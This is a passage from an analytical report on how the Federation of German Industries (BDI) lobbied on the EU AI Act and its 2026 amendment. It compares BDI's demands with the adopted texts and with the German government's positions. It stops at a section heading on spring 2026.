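# The influence of the Federation of German Industries (BDI) on the EU AI Act

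## BDI, the AI Act and how lobbying influence can be judged

The Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI) is the umbrella association of German industry. It lobbied on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, before the EU adopted it in 2024, and again before the EU amended it in July 2026 through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (AI Omnibus). Other associations, individual companies, civil society groups and national governments also tried to influence many of the same clauses, so a match between what BDI wanted and what the law says does not show who brought it about.

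### An association of associations

BDI's members are trade associations, each the main representative of an industrial or service sector in Germany. Companies cannot join directly. BDI's web page *Members* counts 38 associations, but six of them share a single membership, so the entry *Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie e.V.* (2026) in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's public register of lobbyists, gives the number of formal members as 33. Associations fill in their own entries in the register. The 38 associations represent more than 100,000 companies with about eight million employees in Germany. They include ZVEI for the electrical industry and Bitkom for digital companies, both named in the German Business Portal's *The Federation of German Industries (BDI)*. VDMA, the association of machine builders, is also a member and lobbied on the AI Act in its own name as well.

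BDI has a small staff of about 170 people, with offices in Berlin, Brussels, Beijing and Washington. Much of its expertise comes from some 3,000 company and association representatives who volunteer on its committees. In a brochure, BDI (2021) describes these committees as the place where specialists from all sectors work out the positions that the association then puts forward with one voice. A concern raised by machine builders can thus become a demand of German industry as a whole. This also makes BDI's influence hard to isolate, because the machine builders' own association may well have made the same demand already.

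BDI's membership largely explains its approach to AI. BDI's *About us* describes its base as companies from all parts of manufacturing, and most such companies build AI into machines, cars or medical devices, or use it in their own factories. BDI's register entry on how Germany should enforce the AI Act accordingly refers to "manufacturer and user industries". Under the Act, a company that sells a press with an AI-controlled safety guard is a provider, and the factory that buys and runs the press is a deployer, even if neither trains a large language model.

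### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The AI Omnibus added the ninth ban, which covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and applies from 2 December 2026. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet strict requirements, including those on risk management, training data, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems mainly carry transparency duties, and a large remainder of systems pose minimal or no risk.

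The AI Act's effect on manufacturers depends almost entirely on which systems count as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can qualify. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and that law also requires a third-party assessment before sale. AI that decides whether a lift door may close is a plausible candidate, unlike AI that only tunes the lift's energy use. The AI Omnibus now expressly excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience from the definition of safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

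The second route to high-risk classification depends on how a system is used. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, and a system intended for one of them is high-risk whatever product it is part of. A machine builder can therefore come under Annex III simply because its personnel department uses AI to rank applicants. A provider may conclude that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that judgement and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people.

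Annex I has two sections, and a manufacturer's obligations depend heavily on which one covers its product. Section A lists product laws of a common type, such as those for toys, recreational boats and lifts, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to these products, alongside the product law. Section B lists laws for sectors such as aviation and motor vehicles. Only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply directly to products in these sectors. The requirements for high-risk systems affect them indirectly, when the Commission takes those requirements into account in its detailed rules for the sector.

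The AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission must now add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery law. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. How the Commission drafts them will determine whether machine builders have lighter duties or much the same duties under a different law.

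Industry's papers often use two technical terms. *Conformity assessment* is the check, before sale, that a product meets the law. Depending on the product, the manufacturer carries it out alone or brings in a notified body, an officially approved outside testing organisation. For Section A products, the AI Act adds its requirements to the procedure in the product law instead of creating a second one. *Harmonised standards* are technical specifications that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Some product laws also let a manufacturer that applies such standards do without the notified body. Where AI is involved, the manufacturer can do so only if it also applies harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

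The AI standards came late, and so did the appointment of national authorities. EU legislators cited both delays in the recitals of the AI Omnibus (the numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for a law) as grounds for postponing the high-risk rules. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

Chapter V of the AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that integrate their models into other systems. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk have further duties. A manufacturer that uses another company's general-purpose model in its product needs the provider's documentation to meet its own obligations, so its interests can differ from the provider's.

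Some article and annex numbers in BDI's older papers don't match those in the law. The list of product laws, now Annex I, was Annex II in drafts because the Commission's first proposal used Annex I for a list of AI techniques. Annex III kept its number. Parliament's 2023 text covered general-purpose models, then called "foundation models", in Article 28b. Its Article 29a, now Article 27, contained the fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights. The most confusing number is Article 4a, which concerned general-purpose AI in the Council's 2022 position but, since the AI Omnibus, has governed the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias.

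The main dates of the two laws, drawn from European Sources Online, Practice Source's *The AI Act has been published in the EU Official Journal* (2024) and, for the second law, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), are these:

- **April 2021:** the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **6 December 2022:** the Council, in which the national governments sit, adopts its position.
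- **14 June 2023:** the European Parliament adopts its position.
- **9 December 2023:** the two sides reach a deal in the trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission.
- **13 March and 21 May 2024:** Parliament and then the Council approve the text, which enters into force on 1 August.
- **19 November 2025:** the Commission proposes the AI Omnibus.
- **16 and 29 June 2026:** Parliament and then the Council adopt it.
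- **24 July 2026:** the Official Journal publishes it, and it enters into force three days later.

The first law took more than three years and the second about eight months. Legislators hurried the second because, without a deal, the high-risk rules for Annex III uses would have applied from 2 August 2026. That deadline put pressure on every government that wanted a delay, regardless of lobbying.

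### Where a German association can press

BDI can try to shape an EU law in Brussels or in Berlin. In Berlin it can lobby the federal government, which casts Germany's vote in the Council. Laws like the AI Act need a qualified majority there, which means 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany has almost a fifth of that population. It cannot block a law alone, but it is hard to outvote when a few other governments side with it.

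On 29 July 2024, according to the Lobbyregister's *Nationale Durchführung von AI-Act und Data Act* (2026), BDI sent an eight-page paper on German enforcement of the AI Act and the Data Act to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and the ministries of justice, of digital affairs and transport, and of economic affairs. The AI Act was already final by then, so the paper is evidence of how BDI reaches German policymakers but cannot explain the Act's wording.

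BDI deals directly with the Commission and Parliament in Brussels. It has had an office there since 1958 and now shares one with the employers' confederation BDA. When the two parliamentary committees in charge of the AI Act produced their draft report, BDI replied with its *Comments on the IMCO-LIBE Draft Report on the European AI Act*, welcoming many amendments and asking for significant changes to others.

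BDI also works through BusinessEurope, the umbrella group of national business federations. In *A globalised world asks for work to be interconnected across nations*, BDI says it can secure political majorities in the EU only together with its European partners. BusinessEurope's director general says on the same page that members argue at length over a position and then all stick to it. So if a clause from BusinessEurope's paper appears in a law, an outsider will have trouble telling how much of it came from BDI.

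The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that the ambassadors of the member states confirmed the compromise on the AI Omnibus on 13 May 2026. By then, a German position could reflect what BDI had told German ministries, what it had told the Commission a year earlier, or neither.

### Three ways to infer influence

Influence is usually defined as a causal relation in which an actor's preferences help bring about an outcome. The political scientist Andreas Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sorted the attempts to measure it into three methods and explained why influence is hard to measure with any of them. Lobbyists work through several channels, including direct talks, public campaigns, the choice of who holds office, and governments' concern about where business will invest. They are active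 at every stage of policymaking, sometimes before a proposal exists. They also work against each other, so a group that loses may still have prevented a worse outcome.

*Preference attainment* compares what a group wanted with what the law says. BDI judges itself this way: in *Our mission Statement* (2023) it writes that it measures its success by how far its positions become political reality. Researchers have refined the idea. Dür describes a study by Schneider and Baltz of 15 Commission proposals in four countries, which asked whether the lead ministry had moved towards an interest group between its first position and the final national one. In symbols,

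influence = |G − M₁| − |G − M₂|,

where G is the group's ideal position, M₁ the ministry's first position and M₂ the final national position. If an association wants 10 on a ten-point scale and the government moves from 2 to 5, the score is 8 − 5 = 3. If the ministry stood at 10 from the start, the score is zero, even if the association had talked it into that position the year before.

Preference attainment can detect influence that nobody saw, since even secret lobbying has to show in the outcome. But it handles priorities poorly. A group that wins a fifth of its demands looks weak, even if that fifth contains everything it really cared about. Published demands may also be bargaining positions, set high to leave room for concessions. The most serious weakness is that the method cannot show what caused an outcome. Suppose a small association wrote to the Commission in 2025 asking for a later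 start to the high-risk rules, and no official ever opened the letter. The standards were late anyway, the Commission proposed a delay, and the AI Omnibus enacted one. Preference attainment would count the association as fully successful on that demand, even though its letter had no effect.

A lobby can also get false credit for an outcome produced by public opinion, a stronger lobby with the same aim, or a government's own economic plans, so Dür expects preference attainment to overstate influence. Over many laws, some of these errors may cancel out. *When and why does business lose* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) compared the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors with the fate of 70 Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010. Business succeeded less often than citizen groups overall, but it could protect its interests where conflict between interest groups was low or Parliament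 had a restricted role. These findings are a reason not to assume that industry gets its way in Brussels, but they cannot show whether a lobby influenced a particular law. Parliament had a full say on both AI laws, so business lacked the advantage of a restricted parliamentary role.

In *process tracing*, the researcher follows the sequence of decisions to establish what the group wanted, whom it met and when, how officials responded, and whether the text changed afterwards. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the role of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company heads, in the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles based her case on the group's access to leading politicians, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and timing. For BDI, a researcher would set its papers, in date order, beside the federal government's positions and the successive drafts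 of the law. If the government held a view before BDI voiced it, the case that BDI caused that view is much weaker.

The chain nearly always has gaps, especially in a procedure that ends in closed negotiations. A strict researcher who finds no record of a conversation may conclude that there was none, so Dür thinks this method tends to understate influence. Interviews fill some gaps, but lobbyists have reason to boast and officials have reason to insist that they decided alone. Counting meetings does not solve this either, because a lobby may be busy when it is losing or wants to look active to its members, and quiet when officials already anticipate its reaction. Dür's example of such anticipation is the Commission's caution towards farm lobbies.

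The third method relies on *reputation*. Researchers ask lobbyists, officials or outside experts who was influential. This is comparatively easy and in principle covers every channel, including those that leave no documents. However, it measures perceptions of influence. Associations may exaggerate their role to impress members or play it down to avoid mobilising opponents. Dür notes that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained of the other's power. Experts may repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful. Press reports that name BDI as a driving force have the same weakness unless they rest on documents or first-hand accounts.

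Dür advises combining methods, since one method's tendency to overstate influence may partly correct another's tendency to understate it. He admits that conflicting results remain a problem and offers no rule for resolving them. In a single case like BDI's, a sensible approach is to give most weight to demands that were specific, that few others made, and that entered the text after BDI pressed for them. A general call for less bureaucracy meets none of these tests, even if the final law appears to grant it in full.

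## What BDI asked for and what the law says

BDI put its demands in writing while legislators were still negotiating each law, so they can be compared line by line with the published texts. In 2023 it mostly succeeded where the Council or Parliament already shared its view. In 2026 it obtained fixed dates, and machinery got its own regime, but legislators cut back two concessions the Commission had offered.

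### Round one: the AI Act of 2024

In July 2023, a month after Parliament adopted its position, BDI and the employers' confederation BDA set out nine core demands for the trilogue in *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023). On 19 September BDI followed with *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), which goes through the draft article by article. The table compares the main demands from both papers with the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

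| Demand | Outcome in the AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count only self-learning systems as AI | Learning is optional in the definition | Not met |
| Exempt harmless Annex III systems from the high-risk class | Article 6(3) exempts them | Met |
| Let providers certify high-risk systems themselves | Outside assessors only for some biometric systems and where product law requires them | Met |
| Delete the fundamental rights impact assessment | Kept, but for a limited group of users | Partly met |
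| Drop Parliament's duties for foundation models | Basic duties for most models, more for those with systemic risk | Partly met |
| Drop the copyright summary | Providers must publish a summary of training content | Not met |
| Limit labelling to deepfakes | Deepfakes and some texts; providers must also mark synthetic output | Partly met |
| Allow 36 months to comply, perhaps 48 for products | 24 months for Annex III uses, 36 for products | Partly met |

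BDI and BDA wanted the law to cover only systems that keep learning by themselves. This narrow definition would have left out robotics and other technology that factories have used for years. But in the text that the EU Council adopted, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a model that its maker trained once and then froze still counts as AI. BDI also asked for "elements" of autonomy, but the Act has "levels". BDI did get a definition close to the OECD's, though by its own account legislators were already moving towards one.

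The filter for Annex III was BDI's clearest success. In July the two associations urged negotiators to keep Parliament's version and to write the criteria into the law itself, instead of leaving them to national authorities. Article 6(3), in the European Commission's online edition, lists four ways a system can be exempt from the high-risk class: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or only prepares an assessment. BDI had also objected to Parliament's plan to make providers notify a regulator and wait for its answer, and the final text lets providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt.

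On self-certification, BDI and BDA accepted outside checks for especially risky uses in particular sectors. The law comes close to that position. According to a recital of the AI Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that can need an outside assessor. Products follow the assessment procedure in the law that covers them.

BDI called the fundamental rights impact assessment an unjustified barrier to market entry and asked for its "deletion or clarification". The legislators kept the assessment but narrowed it. Article 27 requires it only of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A machine builder that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, is a deployer of a high-risk system but normally does not have to do the assessment. For most of BDI's members, the narrowing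 had nearly the same effect as deletion, so describing the request as "partly met" understates the result.

BDI opposed the foundation-model duties, arguing that a company that trains a general model cannot foresee every use, so responsibility should lie with whoever decides the purpose. It wanted to delete the duty to identify and reduce risks in advance, and it thought governments, not companies, should assess risks to democracy. The legislators replaced Parliament's single set of duties with tiers. Providers of the most capable models must still assess and reduce systemic risks, which Article 3 defines to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But BDI also wanted model providers to share some information so that they could not monopolise it, and the Act requires them to do so.

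Parliament's draft required a public summary of the copyright-protected works used in training. In July, BDI and BDA asked only for clearer terms and a discussion of whether this was feasible. By September, BDI wanted the requirement removed, arguing that the 2019 Copyright Directive already lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining. Article 53 of the Act still requires a public summary, and extends it to all training content.

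BDI opposed Parliament's extension of the labelling requirement to text. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. It also requires them to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way.

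The AI Omnibus changed the AI Act's deadlines. Companies now have 40 months from the Act's entry into force in August 2024 to comply for Annex III uses, and 48 months for products. BDI and BDA had suggested 48 months in July 2023, arguing that standards, authorities and testing bodies would need the time. That forecast proved right, which could explain why the product deadline matches their suggestion, even without any lobbying.

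### Why the first table flatters BDI

BDI said at the start of the September paper that it assumed only points already raised by the Commission, the Council or Parliament could still enter the law. It therefore left out other changes it would have liked and chose among the three institutions' texts. The paper omits demands that had already failed, which raises BDI's apparent success rate. Wherever BDI's choice prevailed, at least one of the three institutions had wanted the same thing.

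The paper has 15 headings with a stated preference. Under two of them, on the rights assessment and on foundation models, BDI rejected all the texts. Under eight it accepted either of two institutions' texts, and under five it backed one. Suppose the negotiators had picked one of the three texts at random each time. BDI would then have matched the result on average in

8 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 7

of the 13 cases where it named a favourite, with no influence at all. Real negotiators merge texts, so the figure is only a rough benchmark, but it shows how little a match means here. Parliament, for example, wanted high-risk systems to record their energy consumption. BDI preferred the Commission's or the Council's text, and Article 12 as adopted contains no such duty. Two of the three institutions had never proposed one.

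Some of BDI's requests went beyond the three texts, and these are more informative. BDI wanted AI in a product to be high-risk only if it directly influenced the safety-relevant elements that made an outside assessment of the product necessary. The 2024 Act does not require this link. It treats the AI as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment for any reason. A rule close to BDI's request came only with the AI Omnibus.

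### Round two: the AI Omnibus of 2026

BDI (2026) responded to the Commission's AI Omnibus proposal on 23 February 2026, before Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May.

| Demand | Outcome in the AI Omnibus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the new dates in the law | Fixed dates | Met |
| Delay all high-risk rules by 24 months | 16 months for Annex III uses, 12 for Annex I products | Partly met |
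| Pass the delay separately, by a fast track | One law for the whole package | Not met |
| Put all of Annex I under Section B logic | Machinery only; possible relief for other products | Partly met |
| Delete the fundamental rights impact assessment | Kept, with less duplication | Not met |
| End registration of systems judged not high-risk | Kept, with fewer details to enter | Not met |
| Allow 12 more months for Article 50(2) and 50(4) | Four months for existing systems under 50(2), none under 50(4) | Partly met |

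The Commission had proposed a delay of up to 16 months for Annex III and up to 12 for Annex I, with a mechanism that let it bring the rules into force earlier. BDI disliked the mechanism because companies could not plan around it, and the legislators replaced it with fixed dates. BDI also thought the delay was too short. It said that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards, and that even one usually takes at least 12 months to put into practice. A 24-month delay would have moved the start to August 2028 for Annex III and August 2029 for Annex I. The legislators chose 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the latest dates possible under the Commission's proposal.

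BDI wanted a separate law for the delay because it considered a timely decision on the full package unrealistic. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the package whole. The package entered into force six days before the old deadline, so BDI got the certainty it had wanted, though not through a separate law.

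The Commission had proposed to exempt providers from registering Annex III systems that they judged not to be high-risk, and BDI welcomed this. The legislators restored the duty to register, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and removed only two items from the registration form.

On transparency, the Commission had proposed giving providers of existing generative systems six more months to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). BDI asked for 12 months, for the same extension for deployers under Article 50(4), and for newer systems to be covered too. The final law gives providers of existing systems four more months, until 2 December 2026, but gives no extension to deployers or to providers of newer systems.

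The formula from Schneider and Baltz's study can be applied here by replacing the ministry's first position with the Commission's proposal and the second with the final law. BDI wanted a grace period of 12 months under Article 50(2). The proposal gave six and the law four, so the score is |12 − 6| − |12 − 4| = −2. BDI wanted the Annex III rules delayed by 24 months, and both the proposal and the law set 16, so the score is |24 − 16| − |24 − 16| = 0. The table records both requests as "partly met". The scores do not measure any influence BDI had on the proposal itself, but they show that the legislators did not move towards BDI on either number after February.

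BDI's demand to delete the rights assessment failed a second time. BDI argued that the assessment covered practically the same ground as the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. It also described the assessment as a duty on providers of high-risk systems, although Article 27 applies only to some deployers. Legislators kept the assessment but addressed the complaint about duplication by letting deployers refer to, or copy in, relevant parts of their data protection assessment.

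Most of BDI's more technical requests also failed. The legislators did not widen the exemption for research, make adaptivity an essential feature of AI, or exclude transfers within a corporate group from "placing on the market". They kept the new technology-based codes for testing bodies, which BDI wanted to delete. BDI also wanted the binding articles to state that later units of an existing AI model benefit from the transition rules, but the legislators left this clarification in a recital.

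Article 69(3), on giving member states timely access to a pool of experts, is a small exception. BDI opposed the proposed deletion of this paragraph, and the final law does not delete it. This is better evidence of influence than the delay, because the request was specific and the text changed after BDI made it, but the gain was very small.

### What the machinery change does in law

The Commission did not propose moving machinery from Section A to Section B. The title of its proposal names two laws to amend, the AI Act and the aviation safety law. The title of the final act, also given in the European Parliament's resolution, adds the Machinery Regulation. The change was therefore made during negotiations in which the German government took part and VDMA made a narrower demand than BDI's.

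EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. Suppose a press has such a system to stop it when a hand comes too close, and suppose the machinery law requires an outside assessment. Under the original AI Act, the manufacturer would have had to meet the high-risk requirements directly. Now that machinery is in Section B, the arrangement works as follows:

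1. Under the amended Article 2(2), most of the AI Act no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery. Article 6(1), which contains the test for high-risk systems in products, still applies. The vision system on the press remains high-risk, but the manufacturer's detailed duties have to come from elsewhere.
2. The Commission must add those duties to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are binding rules that it adopts under a power granted by the legislators. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, or four if either extends the period.
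3. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements start for products still in Section A. Until the machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show compliance.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and, as EUROGIP points out, already covers software, autonomous systems and AI. A press sold in late 2027 must therefore meet general safety rules but none of the AI Act's detailed high-risk requirements. Because of the delay, the same would have been true if machinery had stayed in Section A.

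EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. But the AI Act never required a second procedure for Section A products, so the saving may be smaller than this suggests. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising obligations rather than eliminating them.

The list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must reflect does not include Article 26, which sets the duties of deployers, including employers' duty to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty no longer applies under the AI Act to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine, and the Commission does not have to recreate it. Other labour law may still require employers to inform them. The move does not affect Annex III, so the machine builder's software for ranking applicants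 remains fully under the AI Act.

BDI wanted to merge Sections A and B and apply the more flexible Section B approach to every product, but the legislators moved only one of the twelve laws out of Section A. BDI also wanted a guarantee that sector rules would never go beyond the AI Act. The legislators required the Commission to keep protection for machinery "consistent" with the AI Act, but did not set an express ceiling.

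Makers of medical devices, lifts, toys and other products under the remaining eleven laws got a weaker promise. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it can limit AI Act duties because a product law already offers equivalent or better protection. These limits may not lower the overall level of protection. In September 2023 BDI had named medical devices and aviation as industries that deserved sectoral treatment. Aviation was already in Section B, while medical devices are still in Section A.

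### BDI's own verdict

After the deal in May 2026, BDI's *AI Act Omnibus* welcomed the new dates and the machinery change as "concrete relief for industry". It also said that further adjustments, including closer alignment with product laws, clarifications to the high-risk definition and simpler conformity assessment, "directly reflect input from industrial stakeholders". The statement credits industry in general without singling out BDI. That general claim is plausible, since the legislators wrote in the recitals that consultations with stakeholders had revealed a need for additional measures.

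The evidence from BDI's papers is uneven. On alignment with product laws, the February 2026 paper sought changes in the same direction as the final law but asked for far more. The clarified high-risk definition is closer to what BDI requested in its September 2023 paper. Besides narrowing the term "safety component", the AI Omnibus disregards outside assessments that a product needs solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This is close to BDI's request for a link between the AI and the reason for the assessment. But BDI did not repeat that request in February 2026, so in these two papers it appears only more than two years before the result.

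In February, BDI insisted on preserving manufacturers' internal control procedure for conformity assessment. The final law confirms that a manufacturer need not choose an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI, if the product law offers another route. BDI had less success with the rules for assessors. It wanted testing bodies to be able to use a single application regardless of the product law, but the legislators kept that option dependent on it.

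BDI also wrote that AI systems under the Machinery Regulation "will no longer be automatically classified as high-risk", but their classification was never automatic. They had to meet the test in Article 6(1), which still covers machinery. The narrower definition of "safety component" will take some systems out of the high-risk class, but this applies to lifts and toys as well as machines.

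## What the German government defended under Scholz and Merz

BDI's lobbying in Berlin could change an EU law only if the government took up a demand and then found enough support for it in Brussels. The Scholz and Merz governments both sided with industry on important points, but usually other lobbies or other governments wanted the same thing, and Germany often lost. The best evidence of industry influence is a shift in Germany's position on machinery between February and April 2026.

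### Scholz and the first law

Olaf Scholz led a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats when the Council adopted its position on the AI Act in December 2022. BDI published its two detailed papers for the trilogue seven and nine months later, so they cannot have influenced what Germany accepted in that text. The Council's text may instead have shaped BDI's demands, which were mostly choices among the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's texts.

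The German government's position matched the BDI's more closely in November 2023. Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed stricter duties for the most powerful foundation models, including security tests before release and outside audits afterwards. Germany, France and Italy rejected the proposal at a trilogue meeting on 10 November. They then published a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), a commentary on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog. The commentary objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept to the codes, and that they would face no penalties for breaking them. On 28 November AI experts wrote to the German government warning that an AI Act without foundation models would be a historic failure.

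BDI had opposed the duties Parliament proposed for foundation models well before the joint paper. But its interests differed from those of model developers. The Verfassungsblog article argued that the joint paper would shift costs and liability from the biggest AI companies to the thousands of smaller firms and public bodies that adapt and use their models. Many of the companies BDI represents also adapt and use these models.

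The same author attributed the three governments' stance to pressure from two model developers, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, and did not mention BDI. The commentary cites no meetings or documents, so it is better evidence that the two companies were seen as influential than that they were. The three governments did not get their way, because the final Act contains binding duties for general-purpose models.

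In January 2024 it was unclear whether Germany would approve the finished text. The KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of about 450 German AI companies, said on 26 January that it was surprised by the debate over the government's approval. It disliked parts of the Act, above all the definition of AI, but called rejection risky because the coming European elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months. It preferred that the law be passed and quickly corrected.

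Germany approved the law in early 2024, accepting a definition of AI that both BDI and the AI association had criticised. Neither the association's statement nor the Verfassungsblog commentary links BDI to the joint paper or to Germany's approval. The evidence from the Scholz years shows that BDI and the government sometimes wanted similar things, and that BDI asked for lighter foundation-model rules before the government did, but it does not show that the government acted because of BDI.

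### What Germany asked for under Merz

Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor in May 2025. His government submitted a position paper on 23 October, almost four weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus. Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2025) reported that the government wanted more clarity and less overlap between EU digital laws. Its proposals also covered the relationship between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* reported that the digital ministry wanted a one-year delay, lighter duties for smaller companies and an end to the fundamental rights impact assessment.

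The rights assessment is the clearest case in which BDI asked first, making its request in September 2023, two years before the government's paper. In a reply to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, the federal government confirmed that it had sought deletion in October 2025. It considered the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR sufficient, as BDI had also argued. The government added that its view largely matched Parliament's, but the assessment was not deleted.

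Lobbyists also asked for more than the government was willing to support. A *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, filed in the Lobbyregister in October 2025, called for a delay of at least 24 months and for moving all the high-risk requirements for Section A products into sectoral law. BDI made both demands in February 2026, but Germany adopted neither in its written comments to the Council that month.

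Those comments appear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects the views of 21 governments. Germany called its views preliminary and referred to its October paper and its earlier comments of 16 January. The table compares Germany's requests with those in BDI's 23 February paper, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The German requests come from the February comments, except the one on the rights assessment, which comes from the October paper.

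| Issue | BDI | Germany | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | 24 months later | 12 months later | Same direction, half as long |
| AI in Section A products | Section B logic for all | Keep Section A, but let equivalent product rules count | Similar aim, milder method |
| Annex III systems judged not high-risk | End registration | Keep registration | Opposed |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 12 more months for all | 12 more months for purely industrial systems | Partial match |
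| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Delete | Delete | Match |
| Technology codes for testing bodies | Delete | Delete | Match |
| Single application for testing bodies | Available under every product law | The same | Match |
| AI models shared within a corporate group | Not "placing on the market" | Does not make a company a provider | Match |
| Research exemption | Widen | Clarify, including for open-source models | Broad match |

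The final law did not give BDI and Germany what they had asked for on any of the last six points. If BDI persuaded the government on these points, it gained little. Still, the overlap between their requests is too specific to be chance. Few people outside the testing industry care about technology codes, so ministries and BDI had probably exchanged views or heard from the same companies. The dates do not show who influenced whom, because BDI's paper came only three days before the deadline for the Council comments, and Germany had already submitted two sets of views by then.

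Germany was further from BDI on the delay than the rest of the Council was. BDI wanted a delay until August 2028. The compromise text already set 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and Germany's proposed 12-month delay would have ended four months before that. Germany shared BDI's preference for fixed dates, but so did Denmark, Estonia, Ireland and Sweden.

Germany disagreed with BDI on registration. It argued that without the database, authorities would not know which potentially high-risk systems were in use, and that registering took little effort compared with the assessment a provider has to make anyway. France and Sweden, like BDI, wanted to abolish the duty to register, but the legislators kept it.

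Germany proposed extra time for marking AI-generated content, but only for systems intended exclusively for industrial use. The government said Article 50 was important for democracy and should take effect quickly, but that companies needed time when they supplied AI to other businesses. Like BDI, it wanted the extra time to cover new systems as well as existing ones. Austria, Belgium, Greece, Poland and Spain opposed even the Commission's six-month extension. Poland called the issue a red line, though it would consider three months as a compromise.

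The German government did not visibly support BDI's successful request to keep Article 69(3), on access to experts. None of the 21 governments, including Germany's, objected to deleting the paragraph in this round of comments.

### Germany's first answer on machinery

Germany's main proposal for industry was a *lex specialis* rule, under which a more specific law takes precedence over a general one. If a Section A product law contained specific provisions with the same objective as an AI Act requirement, a manufacturer that met those provisions would automatically meet the requirement too. A maker of medical devices, for instance, would not need two slightly different quality management systems. Where the product law had no such provisions, the AI Act would still apply. Spain supported the idea on condition that the product law was at least as detailed as the AI Act.

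Germany also made a narrower request for machinery. It wanted manufacturers that followed a particular conformity procedure in the Machinery Regulation to satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management, except those on risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Germany also wanted to spare manufacturers from examining risks to fundamental rights that their product obviously did not affect.

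All of this assumed that machinery would stay in Section A. In the same document, Finland mentioned the demand to move all of Section A to Section B. It attributed the demand to Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, and said it needed discussion. BDI was therefore not alone in making its most far-reaching demand, and Germany did not yet support it.

In its comments, the German government wrote that it was examining the effects on industrial companies because of recent questions from industry about legal uncertainty. It did not name BDI or anyone else, but this shows that companies or associations had raised the problem with the government before its position changed.

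### The fight over industrial AI in spring 2026

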